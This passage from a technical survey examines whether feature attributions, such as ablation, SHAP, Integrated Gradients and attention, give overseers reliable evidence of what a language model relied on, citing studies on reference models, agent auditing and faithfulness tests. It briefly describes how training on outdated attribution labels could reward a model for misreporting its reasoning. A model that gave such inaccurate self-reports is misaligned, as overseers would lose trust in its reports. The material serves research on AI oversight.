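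Seed differences do become errors when a claim goes beyond one model. "Debt ratio is the best predictor of default" is a claim about the data, and "this fine-tuning method makes models rely on user hints" is a claim about a training recipe. For either claim, an attribution from one copy is a single observation, however precise the measurement. For the claim about fine-tuning, the spread across copies matters as well as the average. If half the copies rely heavily on hints and half ignore them, the average describes a moderate reliance that no copy has.

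The same problem arises when an overseer applies labels from one checkpoint, or saved version of a model, to another. Suppose an early checkpoint relies on x₁ and a later one on x₂. If the later checkpoint correctly reports using x₂, an overseer using the old label will mark that report wrong. Training on such labels would reward the model for reporting what its earlier version relied on. This can happen within a single training run, since every update changes the model that the labels are supposed to describe.

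Successive checkpoints are usually more similar than copies trained with different seeds, so the low correlations between CamemBERT copies probably overstate how quickly labels go out of date. An overseer can measure this by recomputing labels for a sample of inputs on the current checkpoint and counting how many have changed. Some labels may change because of estimator noise alone, so it also helps to run the attribution method twice on each checkpoint.

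## Using another model's attributions as the reference

Overseers use reference models because of access and cost. But an unrelated model might be a poor guide to what the overseen model did, since even retrained copies of one classifier can rely on different words.

Companies that sell a model through an API (a service that takes prompts and returns outputs) usually keep its internals private, so outsiders can't compute gradients, Integrated Gradients or attention weights. According to *Surrogate Fidelity* (Chlenski, Carmichael and colleagues, 2026), an API at best returns log-probabilities for a few likely next tokens, and the Claude and GPT-5 families return none.

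Ablation works through an API but needs a separate run for each part removed. In *AttriBoT*, Liu, Kandpal and Raffel (2024) point out that scoring every source in a long prompt can take orders of magnitude more compute than generating the answer. For LIME and SHAP, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2025) use 1,000 altered prompts per explanation in *Revitalizing Black-Box Interpretability*, so 50 explanations of GPT-4o take 50,000 queries and cost over $100.

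A smaller open model avoids both problems. For example, *RoPE-LIME* (2026) computes attributions for a closed model's text entirely on a small open model, without querying the closed model again. The reference model is given the overseen model's answer, so it doesn't have to generate the same one. The attribution is the drop in the probability that the reference model assigns to that answer when a passage is removed. This measures the reference model correctly, but whether it also describes the overseen model has to be tested.

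### Measuring attributions through an API

Chlenski and colleagues ran this test on eleven models: four Llama, four Qwen, two GPT and one Gemini. Their main benchmark was BoolQ, in which a model reads a passage and answers a true-or-false question about it. They summarised each answer by its log-odds:

ℓ = log P("true") − log P("false")

A token's log-probability is its logit minus a constant that depends on the logits of the whole vocabulary, which an API doesn't return. The constant is the same for both tokens, so subtracting their log-probabilities cancels it and leaves the difference between their logits. A prompt segment's attribution is then its leave-one-out score, with ℓ as the output.

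If a model gives "true" a probability of 90% and "false" 10%, the log-odds are 2.2. If deleting a sentence changes these to 60% and 40%, the log-odds fall to 0.4, so the sentence scores 1.8. A negative score means the sentence made "false" more likely.

The team made 27,516 such removals from the instructions, questions and passages in 3,270 prompts. For each of the 55 pairs of models, they calculated the squared correlation, r², which is the share of variation in one model's numbers that can be explained by a straight-line function of the other's.

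### Agreement on answers and on attributions

Across the 55 pairs of models, the median r² was 0.72 for the log-odds of the answers and 0.45 for the attributions. The r² for attributions was lower than for answers in every pair. It ranged from 0.03 to 0.83, with the highest value between Llama 3.1-70B and Llama 3.3-70B. When one model was open and the other ran behind an API, as in most uses of a reference model, the median was 0.67 for answers and 0.40 for attributions.

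Noise explains very little of the disagreement. When Chlenski and colleagues ran every model five more times, the results were consistent enough that any pair of models could have reached an r² of at least 0.91. They also shuffled attributions among segments with the same role and position in prompts where the models had given the same answers. The r² after shuffling was 0.18, almost entirely because deleting the question moves any model away from its answer. For passage sentences alone, r² was 0.40 before shuffling and 0.02 after.

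These figures may overstate agreement for some uses, because r² ignores differences in scale, which matter when a fixed threshold turns scores into labels. GPT-4.1's log-odds sometimes exceeded 30 in absolute value, while Llama 3.1-8B's stayed below 10.

### Holding the correct answer fixed

Much of the gap between 0.72 and 0.45 comes from mixing prompts whose answer is "true" with prompts whose answer is "false", rather than from models agreeing on answers while disagreeing on the reasons. Suppose two models give log-odds around +5 when the answer is "true" and around −5 when it is "false", with random variation (a standard deviation of 2) that is unrelated between the models. They would agree only on the answers, yet their r² would be 0.74 over all prompts and zero within each group.

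Attributions are differences between two log-odds for the same question, so this separation largely cancels. Chlenski and colleagues therefore recalculated both measures with the correct answer held fixed:

| Prompts | Answers (r²) | Attributions (r²) |
|---|---|---|
| All | 0.72 | 0.45 |
| Correct answer is "true" | 0.50 | 0.43 |
| Correct answer is "false" | 0.41 | 0.43 |
| "True", and both models right | 0.21 | 0.56 |
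| "False", and both models right | 0.20 | 0.51 |

The reversal in the last two rows is partly an artefact of keeping only prompts that both models answer correctly. This cuts off the log-odds at zero, and a narrower range usually lowers r². Chlenski and colleagues offer it only as a diagnostic.

The correction makes the answers look less alike, but it hardly improves the attributions. Even when both models are right, one model's attributions account for only about half the variation in the other's. Agreement on answers is still useful for choosing a reference model, because the pairs of models that agreed most on answers also tended to agree most on attributions (a rank correlation of 0.94).

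### Other tasks and single words

The team repeated the comparison on three other benchmarks. In ANLI, a model judges whether one statement follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. In WinoGrande, it fills a blank with one of two options, and in RACE, it answers four-choice reading questions.

| Benchmark | Answers | Attributions | Attention | Attention as a predictor of removal effects |
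|---|---|---|---|---|
| BoolQ, sentences | 0.72 | 0.45 | 0.90 | 0.002 |
| BoolQ, single words | 0.72 | 0.17 | 0.80 | 0.002 |
| ANLI, three rounds | 0.44–0.53 | 0.27–0.31 | 0.95 | 0.011–0.016 |
| WinoGrande | 0.22 | 0.15 | 0.85 | 0.018 |
| RACE | 0.79 | 0.33 | 0.91 | 0.044 |

The ANLI and RACE figures use a version of r² that handles several numbers per item, so their size isn't comparable with the others. APIs also left out many of the label scores on ANLI, up to half for one model, and the researchers filled them in with a low value. But the order of the first two columns is consistent. Across all pairs and benchmarks, answers agreed more than attributions in 360 of 385 comparisons.

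Agreement on BoolQ attributions fell from 0.45 to 0.17 when the team removed single words instead of sentences. API noise can't be the cause, because the open models give identical results on every run and their agreement fell just as far. A reference model is therefore better for identifying which sentence mattered than which word did.

### When the reference model picks the right sentence

Results varied widely between prompts around the average of 0.45. Chlenski and colleagues tested how well Qwen 2.5-14B, the best open match for GPT-4o, could identify the passage sentence that most influenced GPT-4o's answer. They ranked prompts by how strongly Qwen's answer depended on a single sentence. In the top third, the two models had the same most influential sentence 82% of the time, compared with 47% for the other prompts. Choosing a sentence at random in the top third would have matched GPT-4o's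 29% of the time, and choosing the one that shared the most words with the question would have matched 63% of the time. So some of the agreement arises because the relevant sentence is obvious to any reader.

Qwen's confidence didn't help find these prompts, because a model can be nearly certain of an answer that doesn't depend on any one sentence. The method also worked mainly when Qwen answered "true", since a "false" answer often depends on something the passage leaves out.

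The results for errors matter most for oversight, because an overseer usually wants an explanation when the model may have gone wrong. When a closed model gave a wrong answer and Qwen made the same mistake, their top sentences matched on 66% to 80% of the top-third prompts, depending on the closed model. When Qwen answered correctly instead, they matched on only 40% to 49%. A more accurate reference model will share fewer of the closed model's mistakes.

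Liu, Yu and colleagues build a similar restriction into their method, which uses a cheap model's LIME or SHAP explanation in place of an expensive model's only if both models give the same answer to that input. For each task, the cheap model must first pass a statistical test of how well its explanations predict the expensive model's outputs on altered prompts. Across 12 models, they report that the method achieves over 90% of the accuracy of the expensive model's own explanations at about 11% of the cost.

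This is encouraging, but the test was set to admit only models that reach 90% on average, so the selection rule accounts for part of the result. The method also gives no explanation for inputs where the models disagree. The test can take up to 50 explanations of the expensive model, or 50,000 queries, so the method saves money only on tasks with many more inputs than the test uses.

### Attention agrees across models but predicts little

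One run of an open model provides all of its attention weights, but on this task the weights had almost no validity as a measure of what drove the answer, even though they were highly consistent between models. The five open models distributed attention similarly across segments, with a median r² of 0.90 between models. However, one model's attention accounted for only about 0.5% of the variation in how removals changed another model's answer.

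The choice of reference model doesn't explain attention's poor match, because the two models' attention patterns are so similar that the second model's own attention can't do much better. For a pair with r² values of 0.90 and 0.005, it could account for at most about 14% of the variance.

Another objection is that attention is never negative, whereas removing text can push the answer either way. Attention did better at predicting the size of the effect regardless of direction, with an r² of 0.20. Part of this came from the question, which receives a lot of attention and strongly affects the answer. Among passage sentences of similar length, r² was about 0.1.

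Results also depend on how researchers summarise attention. One summary averages the weights over the whole network, and another, called rollout, traces them from layer to layer. Each agreed well across models, at 0.90 and 0.86 respectively, but the two had an r² of at most 0.05 with each other. They can't both be good measures of a segment's importance, even though either would have scored well in a reliability study.

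### A consensus of 67 models

*Emergent Structure in the Marginal Attention Space of Language Models* (Maiorca, Nelson and Locatello, 2026) found similar agreement on a much larger scale. It measured how much attention each token in 850 documents received from later positions in 67 open models, averaged over those positions and adjusted for the token's place in the document. These scores make up a model's profile of a document. On average, one model's profile had a rank correlation of 0.76 with another model's profile of the same document, 0.84 with the average of five others, and 0.87 with the average of all 66 others. Its correlation with the average profile of a different document was about 0.02.

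Comparing a model with an average raises its correlation, as it did for the retrained copies in Loncour and colleagues' study, and this alone would produce roughly the rise from 0.76 to 0.87. If two models correlate at ρ on average, a model's expected correlation with the average of k others is

ρ√k / √[1 + (k − 1)ρ]

For ρ = 0.76, this gives 0.85 with five models and 0.87 with 66.

Maiorca and colleagues also found evidence that attention reflects how much each token influences the model. In one small model, the attention profile had a correlation of 0.64 with a gradient-based measure of that influence. This is compatible with the 0.5% above because the two studies measured different effects. The gradient measure covers a token's influence on the model's predictions at every later position, while Chlenski and colleagues measured the effect of deleting text on one answer. A word can help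 a model predict the rest of its sentence without affecting whether the final answer is "true" or "false".

Maiorca and colleagues describe the shared profile as a property of the text. In support, they report that gradient influence in Mamba models, which have no attention mechanism, matched the consensus nearly as well as a standard model's did. If they are right, the consensus is of little use for finding out what a particular model did, because nearly every model would produce the same profile, whether it had followed a safety instruction or ignored it.

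Some attributions carry information about the particular model they come from. In *ABLE*, Wang, Hou and colleagues (2026) used Gradient × Input to score the words of 1,200 multiple-choice questions for 239 models. From these scores they could predict with 87% accuracy whether two models had a documented relationship, such as one being a fine-tuned version of the other. Always answering "unrelated" would have scored about 67%, because there were two unrelated pairs for every related one. An overseer who substitutes one model's attributions for another's loses this information about how the models differ.

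### Tracing the actions of agents

The best case for reference models comes from work on agents, models that use tools to carry out tasks. In *Auditing Agent Actions Through Query-Conditioned Attribution*, Liu, Venkateswaran and colleagues (2026) built a benchmark of 1,396 questions about recorded actions, such as which policy governed a cancellation or where a reservation number came from. Small open models rank the earlier steps using gradients and the similarity between each step and the question. A combination of three of them, with another small model to settle disagreements, found the correct source 64.5% of the time, compared with 60.4% for Claude Sonnet 4.6 reading the whole record.

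Across the five reference models tested, attribution quality did not rise steadily with a model's ability to reproduce the agent's actions. The team used actions by Qwen3.5-9B, whose weights are public, so the acting model could also serve as its own reference. Two Granite models were much worse than Qwen3.5-9B at reproducing the recorded actions, yet they ranked the correct sources higher than it did.

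This doesn't contradict Chlenski and colleagues, because the two studies define a correct attribution differently. In the agent benchmark, people and an AI model annotated the source of each action from the visible record. Two reviewers agreed on 97% of the 109 cases that both checked, but reviewers flagged 18% of all cases because another source was also plausible. The paper states that these labels are distinct from what caused the action inside the acting model.

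In one case, a tool returned a customer's ZIP code at step 12, and the agent reused it at step 17 and later entered it in an address update. The annotated source is step 12, where the code first appeared. Ablation might well score both steps zero because each can replace the other, like two passages that contain the same answer.

Attributions from a model that reads the record well can therefore score higher on this benchmark than the acting model's own, without revealing anything about the acting model's computation. If an agent cancelled a booking because it had misread an irrelevant rule, the benchmark could even penalise an attribution that pointed to that rule.

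Reference models also made some of the same errors. On questions about where a value came from, the combined system was right 37% of the time, against 68% for Claude Sonnet 4.6, and most of its mistakes came from choosing a later mention of the right value. The system accepted any step that all three models ranked first. When the researchers let the fourth model choose every time instead, accuracy rose to 45%, so the unanimous choices were often wrong.

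### Which claims need queries to the overseen model

| Claim | Evidence needed |
|---|---|
| The record contains the source of this value or rule | A reference model, with a check of the record |
| These passages are the ones to test first | A reference model that has passed a trial on the same task |
| The overseen model's answer depends on this passage | Ablation on the overseen model |
| The passage counted against the answer, or its effect passed a threshold | Ablation on the overseen model |
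| This passage led the overseen model into an error | Ablation on the overseen model |

The evidence for the second claim is fairly good. Liu, Kandpal and Raffel found that small models from the same family as a 70-billion-parameter model could discard half the sources in a prompt and keep 90% of the important ones, compared with 50% if half were discarded at random. Their method then deletes the discarded sources and scores the rest with the large model, which saves computation but can change the result. In the earlier example with two passages that both contain the answer, discarding one raises the other's leave-one-out score from 0 to 1. An overseer who wants to know what mattered in the original prompt should use the small model only to choose which passages to test, then remove each one separately from the full prompt.

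The reference model can be tested with relatively few queries to the overseen model. BoolQ prompts have about eight segments each, so a full set of ablations on 100 of them takes roughly 940 queries. The sample should include prompts where the two models give different answers, because prompts with shared answers leave out most of the cases an overseer worries about. Training the reference model to predict the overseen model's ablation results might improve it, but collecting the training data requires the same kind of queries.

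The overseer can test the last three claims even through an API that returns no log-probabilities, by asking the question several times with and without the passage and counting the answers, as Zhou and colleagues did with user suggestions. Deleting text has its own problems, such as leaving a prompt unlike anything the model normally sees, but the answers at least come from the model under investigation.

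## Testing attributions against changes to the input

Agreement between models or methods can't show that an attribution is correct. The usual test of correctness is to change the parts of the input that the attribution ranks highest and see what happens to the output. Two common measures come from ERASER, a 2020 benchmark for explanations of language models:

comprehensiveness = f(x) − f(x without the top k parts)

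sufficiency = f(x) − f(only the top k parts)

If the top-ranked parts of the input drove the output, removing them should lower it a lot, and keeping only them should lower it little. A good attribution therefore has a high comprehensiveness score and, confusingly, a low sufficiency score.

We can try both measures on the earlier three-feature function, f = x₁ + x₂ − x₁x₂ + 0.3x₃, which equals 1.3 when every feature is present. When x₁ and x₂ tie, the table uses x₁, but x₂ would give the same numbers.

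| Top features | Ranked highest by | Comprehensiveness (higher is better) | Sufficiency (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| x₃ | Gradient, leave-one-out | 0.3 | 1.0 |
| x₁ | Shapley, Integrated Gradients | 0 | 0.3 |
| One random feature | | 0.10 | 0.53 |
| x₃ and x₁ | Gradient, leave-one-out | 0.3 | 0 |
| x₁ and x₂ | Shapley, Integrated Gradients | 1.0 | 0.3 |
| Two random features | | 0.53 | 0.10 |

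With one feature, the gradient scores better on comprehensiveness and Shapley values score better on sufficiency. With two features, the results reverse on both measures. In every case, the attribution scores better than random features on one measure and worse on the other. An overseer who ran only one of these four tests would find a clear winner, but which method won would depend on the test.

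The random rows are necessary because removing almost anything can change the output. In *ICE*, Basu and Chakraborty (2026) ran 120 tests to see which steps mattered in models' written reasoning. They judged each result once by its raw score and once against random sets of steps. The verdicts differed in 53 tests, and in 49 of those the result passed on its raw score but not against the random sets. In one test, comprehensiveness was high, at 0.95, but the chosen steps beat only 19% of the random sets.

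### Inputs unlike the training data

Deletion can also mislead because it creates inputs unlike any the model was trained on. The output may then change because the input is strange, even if the deleted part did not matter.

Sridhar, Xue and Wong (2026), in *Missingness Bias Calibration in Feature Attribution Explanations*, describe a classifier that correctly detected a tumor in an intact brain scan. When they blacked out irrelevant areas and left the tumor visible, it predicted "healthy". Blacking out patches systematically pushed predictions towards "healthy", even when the researchers spared the central patches, where tumors were most likely to be. A deletion test on this model would therefore score irrelevant patches as important to the diagnosis.

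Researchers have tried filling the gaps with realistic content, retraining the model on damaged inputs and redesigning the network. Sridhar and colleagues propose a fix that needs less computation. They leave the network unchanged and fit a linear correction to its output scores so that predictions on damaged inputs match those on intact ones. With this correction, LIME and SHAP did better on sufficiency on the brain scans.

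However, the correction aims to reproduce the prediction for the intact input even when the deletion removed the tumor itself, so it may hide some real effects along with the false ones. It also produces attributions for a corrected model, whereas an overseer usually wants to know about the deployed one.

### Changing the replacement text

Basu and Chakraborty measured how much the choice of replacement matters for language models. They tested attention and gradient attributions on seven models with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters, using four English datasets. For each text, they kept the 20% of tokens with the highest scores and either deleted the rest or replaced them with tokens from other texts in the dataset. They call the second option retrieval infill. They then calculated how much of the prediction survived:

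retention = [f(kept tokens) − f(empty text)] / [f(full text) − f(empty text)]

Suppose a model gives "a gorgeous, witty, seductive movie" a 0.78 probability of being positive, and an empty text 0.50. If we delete every word except "gorgeous" and "seductive", the probability is 0.72. Retention is the share of the original 0.28 gain over the empty text that remains, so here it is 0.22/0.28 = 0.79. If we infill the other words instead of deleting them, the text becomes "gorgeous a seductive an", the probability falls to 0.61, and retention is 0.39.

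The next step is to repeat the calculation for 50 random sets of the same size. In this example, the chosen words beat 46 of the 50 sets under deletion, a win rate of 92%. Under infill they beat 34, or 68%. Even the 92% is modest evidence for a single text, because the p-value is (1 + 4)/51, or about 0.10, so the test needs many texts.

Basu and Chakraborty count an average win rate above 55% as evidence of faithfulness. Switching from deletion to infill moved 5 of the 28 attention results (18%) across that line. Some results barely changed, but others changed enormously:

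| Model, task and attribution | Win rate with deletion | Win rate with infill |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2, sentence pairs, attention | 86.4% | 42.6% |
| Llama 3.2, sentence pairs, gradient | 83.7% | 83.4% |
| Llama 3.2, long film reviews, attention | 71.3% | 91.8% |
| Qwen 2.5, sentence pairs, attention | 77.3% | 77.5% |

On the sentence pairs, attention looks slightly better than the gradient for Llama 3.2 if we delete text, and far worse if we replace it with infill. Neither deletion nor infill was consistently stricter. Deletion tended to give higher win rates on short texts, while infill gave higher win rates for most models on long reviews, perhaps because deleting 80% of a long review leaves little that resembles a review.

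Under deletion, 18 of 56 combinations of model, dataset and attribution method had win rates below 50%, meaning that random tokens did better than the ones the method chose. Fourteen of the 18 used the gradient, which often gave its top scores to words such as "a" at the start of a sentence. At least four of the 18 win rates were within 2.5 points of 50%, which chance could explain with 500 texts, but chance could not explain the gradient's win rate of 29.5% for GPT-2 on sentence pairs.

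Basu and Chakraborty recommend using at least two replacements and treating a gap between their results as uncertainty. This is sensible, but a small gap is weaker evidence than it seems, because both tests can give the model unfamiliar inputs. For example, "gorgeous a seductive an" is no more natural than "gorgeous seductive". Human judgment doesn't resolve the uncertainty either, since on three models, an attribution's overlap with the words people had marked as important had almost no correlation with its win rate (absolute value below 0.04).

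### Disagreement among the tests

Other faithfulness tests disagree too. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Metrics*, the 2019 study that treated images as raters, examined three tests on an image classifier. The first removes the highest-scored pixels first and measures how quickly the classifier's confidence falls. The second removes the lowest-scored pixels first, which should make confidence fall slowly. The third removes single pixels and correlates each pixel's score with the resulting change in output.

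Krippendorff's alpha measured how consistently each test ranked the attribution methods from image to image. Across all versions of the tests, it ranged from 0.04 to 0.48, below the 0.65 that researchers often treat as a minimum. The highest value was inflated by the inclusion of an edge detector, which was easy to rank because it marks outlines without using the classifier. Without it, the highest alpha was 0.37. The average ranking may therefore be a poor predictor of which method is best for a new image. The tests could still be valid, since different methods could really be better on different images.

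Stronger evidence against these tests is that the ranking of methods reversed when the lowest-scored pixels were removed first, and the edge detector was among the best. It gives low scores to large blocks of plain color, and replacing those with the average color loses little information. Since an edge detector doesn't use the model, a test on which it does well must measure something besides how well a method reflects the model.

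Barr, Fatsi and colleagues (2023), in *The Disagreement Problem in Faithfulness Metrics*, found little consensus among three tests on tabular data. To check the tests against a known answer, they started with correct attributions for a logistic regression and shuffled a growing share of them between rows, which made the attributions steadily worse. Scores worsened steadily on only one test, which removes features in order of importance and tracks the model's performance.

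Another of their tests adds noise to the top k features and measures the change in output. On a spam dataset, one baseline for Integrated Gradients scored best when k was 11 or less, a second from 12 to 41, and a third above that. With one type of noise, random scores did better than a real attribution. The remaining test rates an attribution by its similarity to the others. Barr and colleagues point out that this test will probably pick a bad attribution if most of the candidates are bad.

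The problem extends to written explanations. *When Do Explanations Help In-Context Learning?* (2026) applied two faithfulness tests to four language models' explanations of their commonsense answers, and the tests gave opposite results for 48% of the explanations. The numbers of disagreements in each direction imply a kappa of at most 0.07, so the tests agreed hardly more often than chance would predict.

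Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026), in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, argue that such disputes are mostly about how to specify faithfulness. All the tests they examine compare an explanation with the model's behavior, but the same explanation can be interpreted in different ways. A list of important words might mean that the model's answer depends on them, which a comprehensiveness test checks, or that they are enough to produce the answer, which a sufficiency test checks. Someone running a test has to choose which claim to check, which altered inputs to use, and how to combine the results. Shanklin and colleagues describe eight existing tests in terms of these choices and argue that the choices should depend on the intended use.

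This explains the three-feature example well, where x₁ is nearly enough by itself but not necessary. It explains less of the disagreement in the 2019 study, where replacing pixels with random colors instead of the average color changed which method ranked first. Few overseers have a reason to care which replacement is used, so that difference looks more like measurement error. Shanklin and colleagues allow for this by leaving open whether the choice of replacement belongs to the definition of faithfulness or to the procedure for measuring it.

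### Randomizing the model's weights

Another check changes the model instead of the input. Replacing a trained network's weights with random numbers erases everything it learned, so its attributions should change.

In *Local Explanation Methods for Deep Neural Networks Lack Sensitivity to Parameter Values*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) reported that several methods, including Integrated Gradients, gave similar attributions before and after the network's parameters were randomized. Sundararajan and Taly (2018) replied in a note on that paper that the Integrated Gradients scores looked similar because the team had ignored their signs and included pixels that must score zero.

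On images of handwritten digits, about 80% of the pixels are black. With a black baseline, Integrated Gradients gives these pixels a score of zero for any network. The shared zeros raise the rank correlation between attributions. Two attributions with these zeros in common and unrelated positive scores elsewhere have a rank correlation of about 0.98. When Sundararajan and Taly left out the black pixels, the correlation between the trained and randomized networks fell to about 0.4. The remaining correlation came from the method's formula, which multiplies both sets of scores by the same pixel values. When they kept the signs of the scores, the correlation fell to zero even with the black pixels included.

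*Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018), a later and larger study by the original team, reported correlations both with and without signs. The plain gradient passed the test. Guided Backpropagation, a variant that discards negative values as it works back through the network, gave almost the same attributions however many layers the team randomized. For Integrated Gradients, the signed correlation fell to zero almost immediately, but the unsigned one stayed high and the pictures still showed the object's outline.

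Both sides were therefore partly right. Signed Integrated Gradients scores depend on what the network learned. But many users rank features by the absolute value of the score, and such a ranking can look plausible for a network that has learned nothing.

A method that fails the test on one dataset may pass it on another. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) found that Guided Backpropagation passed on images containing several objects, only one of which determined the label. Passing is also weak evidence for a method, because scores that changed arbitrarily with the weights would pass too.

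### Checking the reliability of an ablation

An ablation is also a measurement, so anyone using its result as a label should first check that the result is repeatable. Han and Kim (2026), in *Ablation-Corrected Evaluation of Attribution Maps in Echocardiographic Ejection-Fraction Models*, checked this for two models that use ultrasound videos to estimate how much blood the heart pumps out with each beat. Researchers usually judge attributions for such models by how well they overlap with a doctor's outline of the left ventricle, the heart's main pumping chamber.

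Han and Kim tested whether the models used the ventricle at all. They replaced it with pixels sampled from elsewhere in the scan and, separately, replaced a control region of the same size. Their measure of dependence was

u = |change in estimate after replacing the ventricle| − |change after replacing the control region|

The replacement pixels and the position of the control region are random, so u varies between repetitions. Han and Kim ran two independent batches, A and B, for each video, with three random draws in each. The reliability of the combined result is

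λ = Cov(A, B) / Var((A + B)/2)

The covariance estimates how much the videos really differ, because the random errors in the two batches are unrelated. The denominator also includes the error that remains after averaging. If the batches have equal variances and a correlation of 0.92, λ is 0.96. Across three conditions, λ ranged from 0.90 to 0.98, so chance had little influence on which videos showed dependence.

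| | Video transformer | Convolutional network |
|---|---|---|
| Overlap with the ventricle, relative to chance | 3.55 | 4.20 |
| Effect of replacing the ventricle, relative to control | 2.0 | 6.0 |
| Videos where replacing neither the ventricle nor the highlighted region mattered | 62% | 13% |
| How well overlap predicts dependence (0.5 is chance) | 0.52 | 0.67 |

The models differed by only 18% in overlap but by a factor of three in how much they depended on the ventricle. For the transformer, high overlap on a video did not indicate whether the model had used the ventricle there. The comparison used a different attribution method for each model, so it can't separate the effect of the model on overlap from that of the method. This doesn't affect the results within each model.

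High reliability didn't make the ablation valid. The doctors had outlined the ventricle in only two of the 32 frames, so Han and Kim replaced it in those two. This had no more effect than replacing the control region, and in 95% of videos no replacement had any effect. The model could still use the other 30 frames, which showed the ventricle. Repeating the ablation wouldn't have exposed the problem, because every repetition would have left those 30 frames unchanged.

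### Equal scores and opposite behavior

People often use attributions to predict what would happen if an input changed. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proves that a large class of methods can't do this reliably without further assumptions.

Suppose two models score loan applications using only income, x. The baseline is 0 and the applicant's income is 1.

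- Model A computes f(x) = x.
- Model B computes f(x) = 3x up to x = 0.5, and f(x) = 2 − x above that.

Both models output 0 at the baseline and 1 for the applicant. Integrated Gradients and SHAP are complete, meaning their scores add up to the difference between those two outputs, so income, the only feature, scores 1 in both models. But if the applicant's income rises to 1.1, model A's output rises to 1.1 and model B's falls to 0.9, so the attribution doesn't show whether a higher income would help.

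Adding more features doesn't solve this. Integrated Gradients and SHAP are also linear in the sense Bilodeau and colleagues use, which means that if a model adds up separate functions of each feature, each feature's score depends only on its own function. If we added the same function of savings to both models, income would still score 1 in each.

The theorem generalizes the example. Suppose an overseer uses only the attribution to decide between two descriptions of a model's behavior near an input, such as "the output rises with income" and "the output falls with income". Specificity is the lowest probability of choosing the first description over all models it fits, and sensitivity is the same for the second. For any complete and linear method, and any way of using its scores,

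specificity + sensitivity ≤ 1

A coin flip already achieves 1. The theorem requires a feature that can vary continuously around the input, a baseline that includes values outside that neighborhood, and a family of models flexible enough to combine any local behavior with piecewise linear behavior elsewhere. Neural networks are usually flexible enough.

This worst-case result doesn't show that SHAP is useless on every model, and attributions might be more reliable on trained networks than on the constructed ones. Bilodeau and colleagues therefore trained ten networks on each of eight datasets. They tested whether attributions showed which direction to move a feature and whether small changes to it mattered. SHAP and Integrated Gradients were close to guessing in almost every case. The gradient, SmoothGrad and LIME did much better on some tabular datasets, but on images no method was much better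 than guessing.

Integrated Gradients was never meant to predict the effects of small changes to the input, but people use attribution scores this way. Bilodeau and colleagues cite a study of cancer trials that took Shapley values near zero to mean that an eligibility rule had no effect on the trial's result.

Their remedy is to define the question and query the model directly. To find out whether a feature matters near an input, we can try n random values within a distance δ and see whether any of them changes the output by more than ε. If the output can't change faster than L per unit of the feature, the test never raises a false alarm, and it detects a real effect with probability

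1 − [1 − 2ε/(Lδ)]ⁿ

With L = 1, δ = 0.05 and ε = 0.01, five queries give a 92% chance of detection. The number of queries needed rises exponentially with the number of features that can change together, reaching roughly 20,000 for ten features. Direct testing therefore takes few queries when checking a specific suspicion about one feature, but is impractical for searching every combination.

### When two inputs can replace each other

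Making a specific change to the input, such as removing a user's hint, gives better evidence of that change's effect than any attribution does. This test doesn't require a theory of how to divide credit among parts of the input, and an attribution that predicts a different result is wrong about that change.

The result can still be misleading when used to answer a broader question, because removing one part at a time misses the influence of any part that has a substitute. This happens with the two passages that both contain the answer. In the heart study, the 30 intact frames masked the ventricle's influence in the same way.

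Keeping only one part at a time helps to find such cases. In the three-feature function, removing x₁ leaves the output at 1.3, as removing an irrelevant feature would. But x₁ by itself produces an output of 1, whereas an irrelevant feature would produce 0. If removing a part barely changes the output, but the part by itself produces most of it, the part probably has a substitute. This check removes most of the input, so it is especially prone to the problem of unfamiliar inputs.

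The overseer can also remove parts in pairs. A prompt with eight passages has 28 pairs, but one with 100 sentences has 4,950. Removing pairs will also miss an answer that appears three times, because one copy always remains. It is usually better to group passages that contain the same information and remove each group together.

Inputs that only work together cause the opposite problem. If f = x₁x₂ and both features equal 1, removing either one lowers the output from 1 to 0. Each gets a leave-one-out score of 1, so the scores add up to twice the output. Both results are correct, but we can't read them as shares of the credit.

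An ablation also doesn't show how the model used the information. Han and Kim note that a model could get equivalent information from the heart muscle around the ventricle, in which case their test would indicate that it didn't use the ventricle. Their replacement preserves the ventricle's position, so a model that relied only on position would appear to ignore the ventricle. Ablation is therefore good ground truth for a claim such as "replacing this passage with that text changes the answer". Broader claims, such as "the model ignored this passage", need several different ablations.

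### Whether methods that agree pass the causal test

Overseers would need fewer interventions if agreement between attribution methods were a good sign that they were right. Xie and Al-Moubayed (2026), in *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method*, tested whether it is, using features inside GPT-2 Small. They extracted these features with a sparse autoencoder, which splits a network's internal activity into thousands of features meant to be easier to interpret. They trained a small neural network, called a probe, to predict from the features whether a film review was positive.

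SHAP, Integrated Gradients and Gradient × Input ranked the importance of 116 features to the probe fairly similarly, with rank correlations of 0.42 to 0.80. To test each feature's causal effect, Xie and Al-Moubayed increased it inside GPT-2 and measured the change in how likely the model was to predict "wonderful" rather than "awful".

| Method | Correlation with the size of the effect | Correlation with its direction |
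|---|---|---|
| SHAP | 0.28 | −0.16 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.28 | −0.05 |
| Gradient × Input | 0.20 | −0.03 |

The methods that agreed with each other did poorly on the causal test. Their scores were only weakly related to the size of the effects and did not predict their direction. Gradient × Input's correlation with effect size was not statistically significant.

However, the attributions may still have been right about the probe. They explained the probe's output, while the intervention measured GPT-2's choice of words, and the two may depend on different features. With a simpler, linear probe, all three methods gave identical scores, which were exactly right by their own definitions, but the scores' correlation with the size of the effects on GPT-2 was still only 0.26. The methods' perfect agreement about the probe was therefore weak evidence about GPT-2, much as attention patterns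 agreed across models but did not predict the effects of removing text.

The failure to predict direction may also come from averaging. Xie and Al-Moubayed averaged each feature's signed scores over 2,000 sentences. The scores measured departures from the feature's average in 100 background sentences from the same dataset. With the linear probe, those departures largely cancel out, so the sign of the average depends heavily on which background sentences were sampled. Scores for individual sentences predicted direction better, but the correlations among active features were still only 0.14 for the linear probe and 0.09 for the neural network.

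The researchers also tested whether SHAP could pick out the features whose activity changed after edits with a known effect. It scored 0.79, where 0.5 is chance, when they added a clause expressing an opinion to a neutral sentence, but 0.52 when they deleted the one emotional word from a sentence. GPT-2's preference between "wonderful" and "awful" still moved in the expected direction for 77% of the deletions, so the deletion usually had an effect that SHAP failed to locate.

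## Grading and training models with attributions

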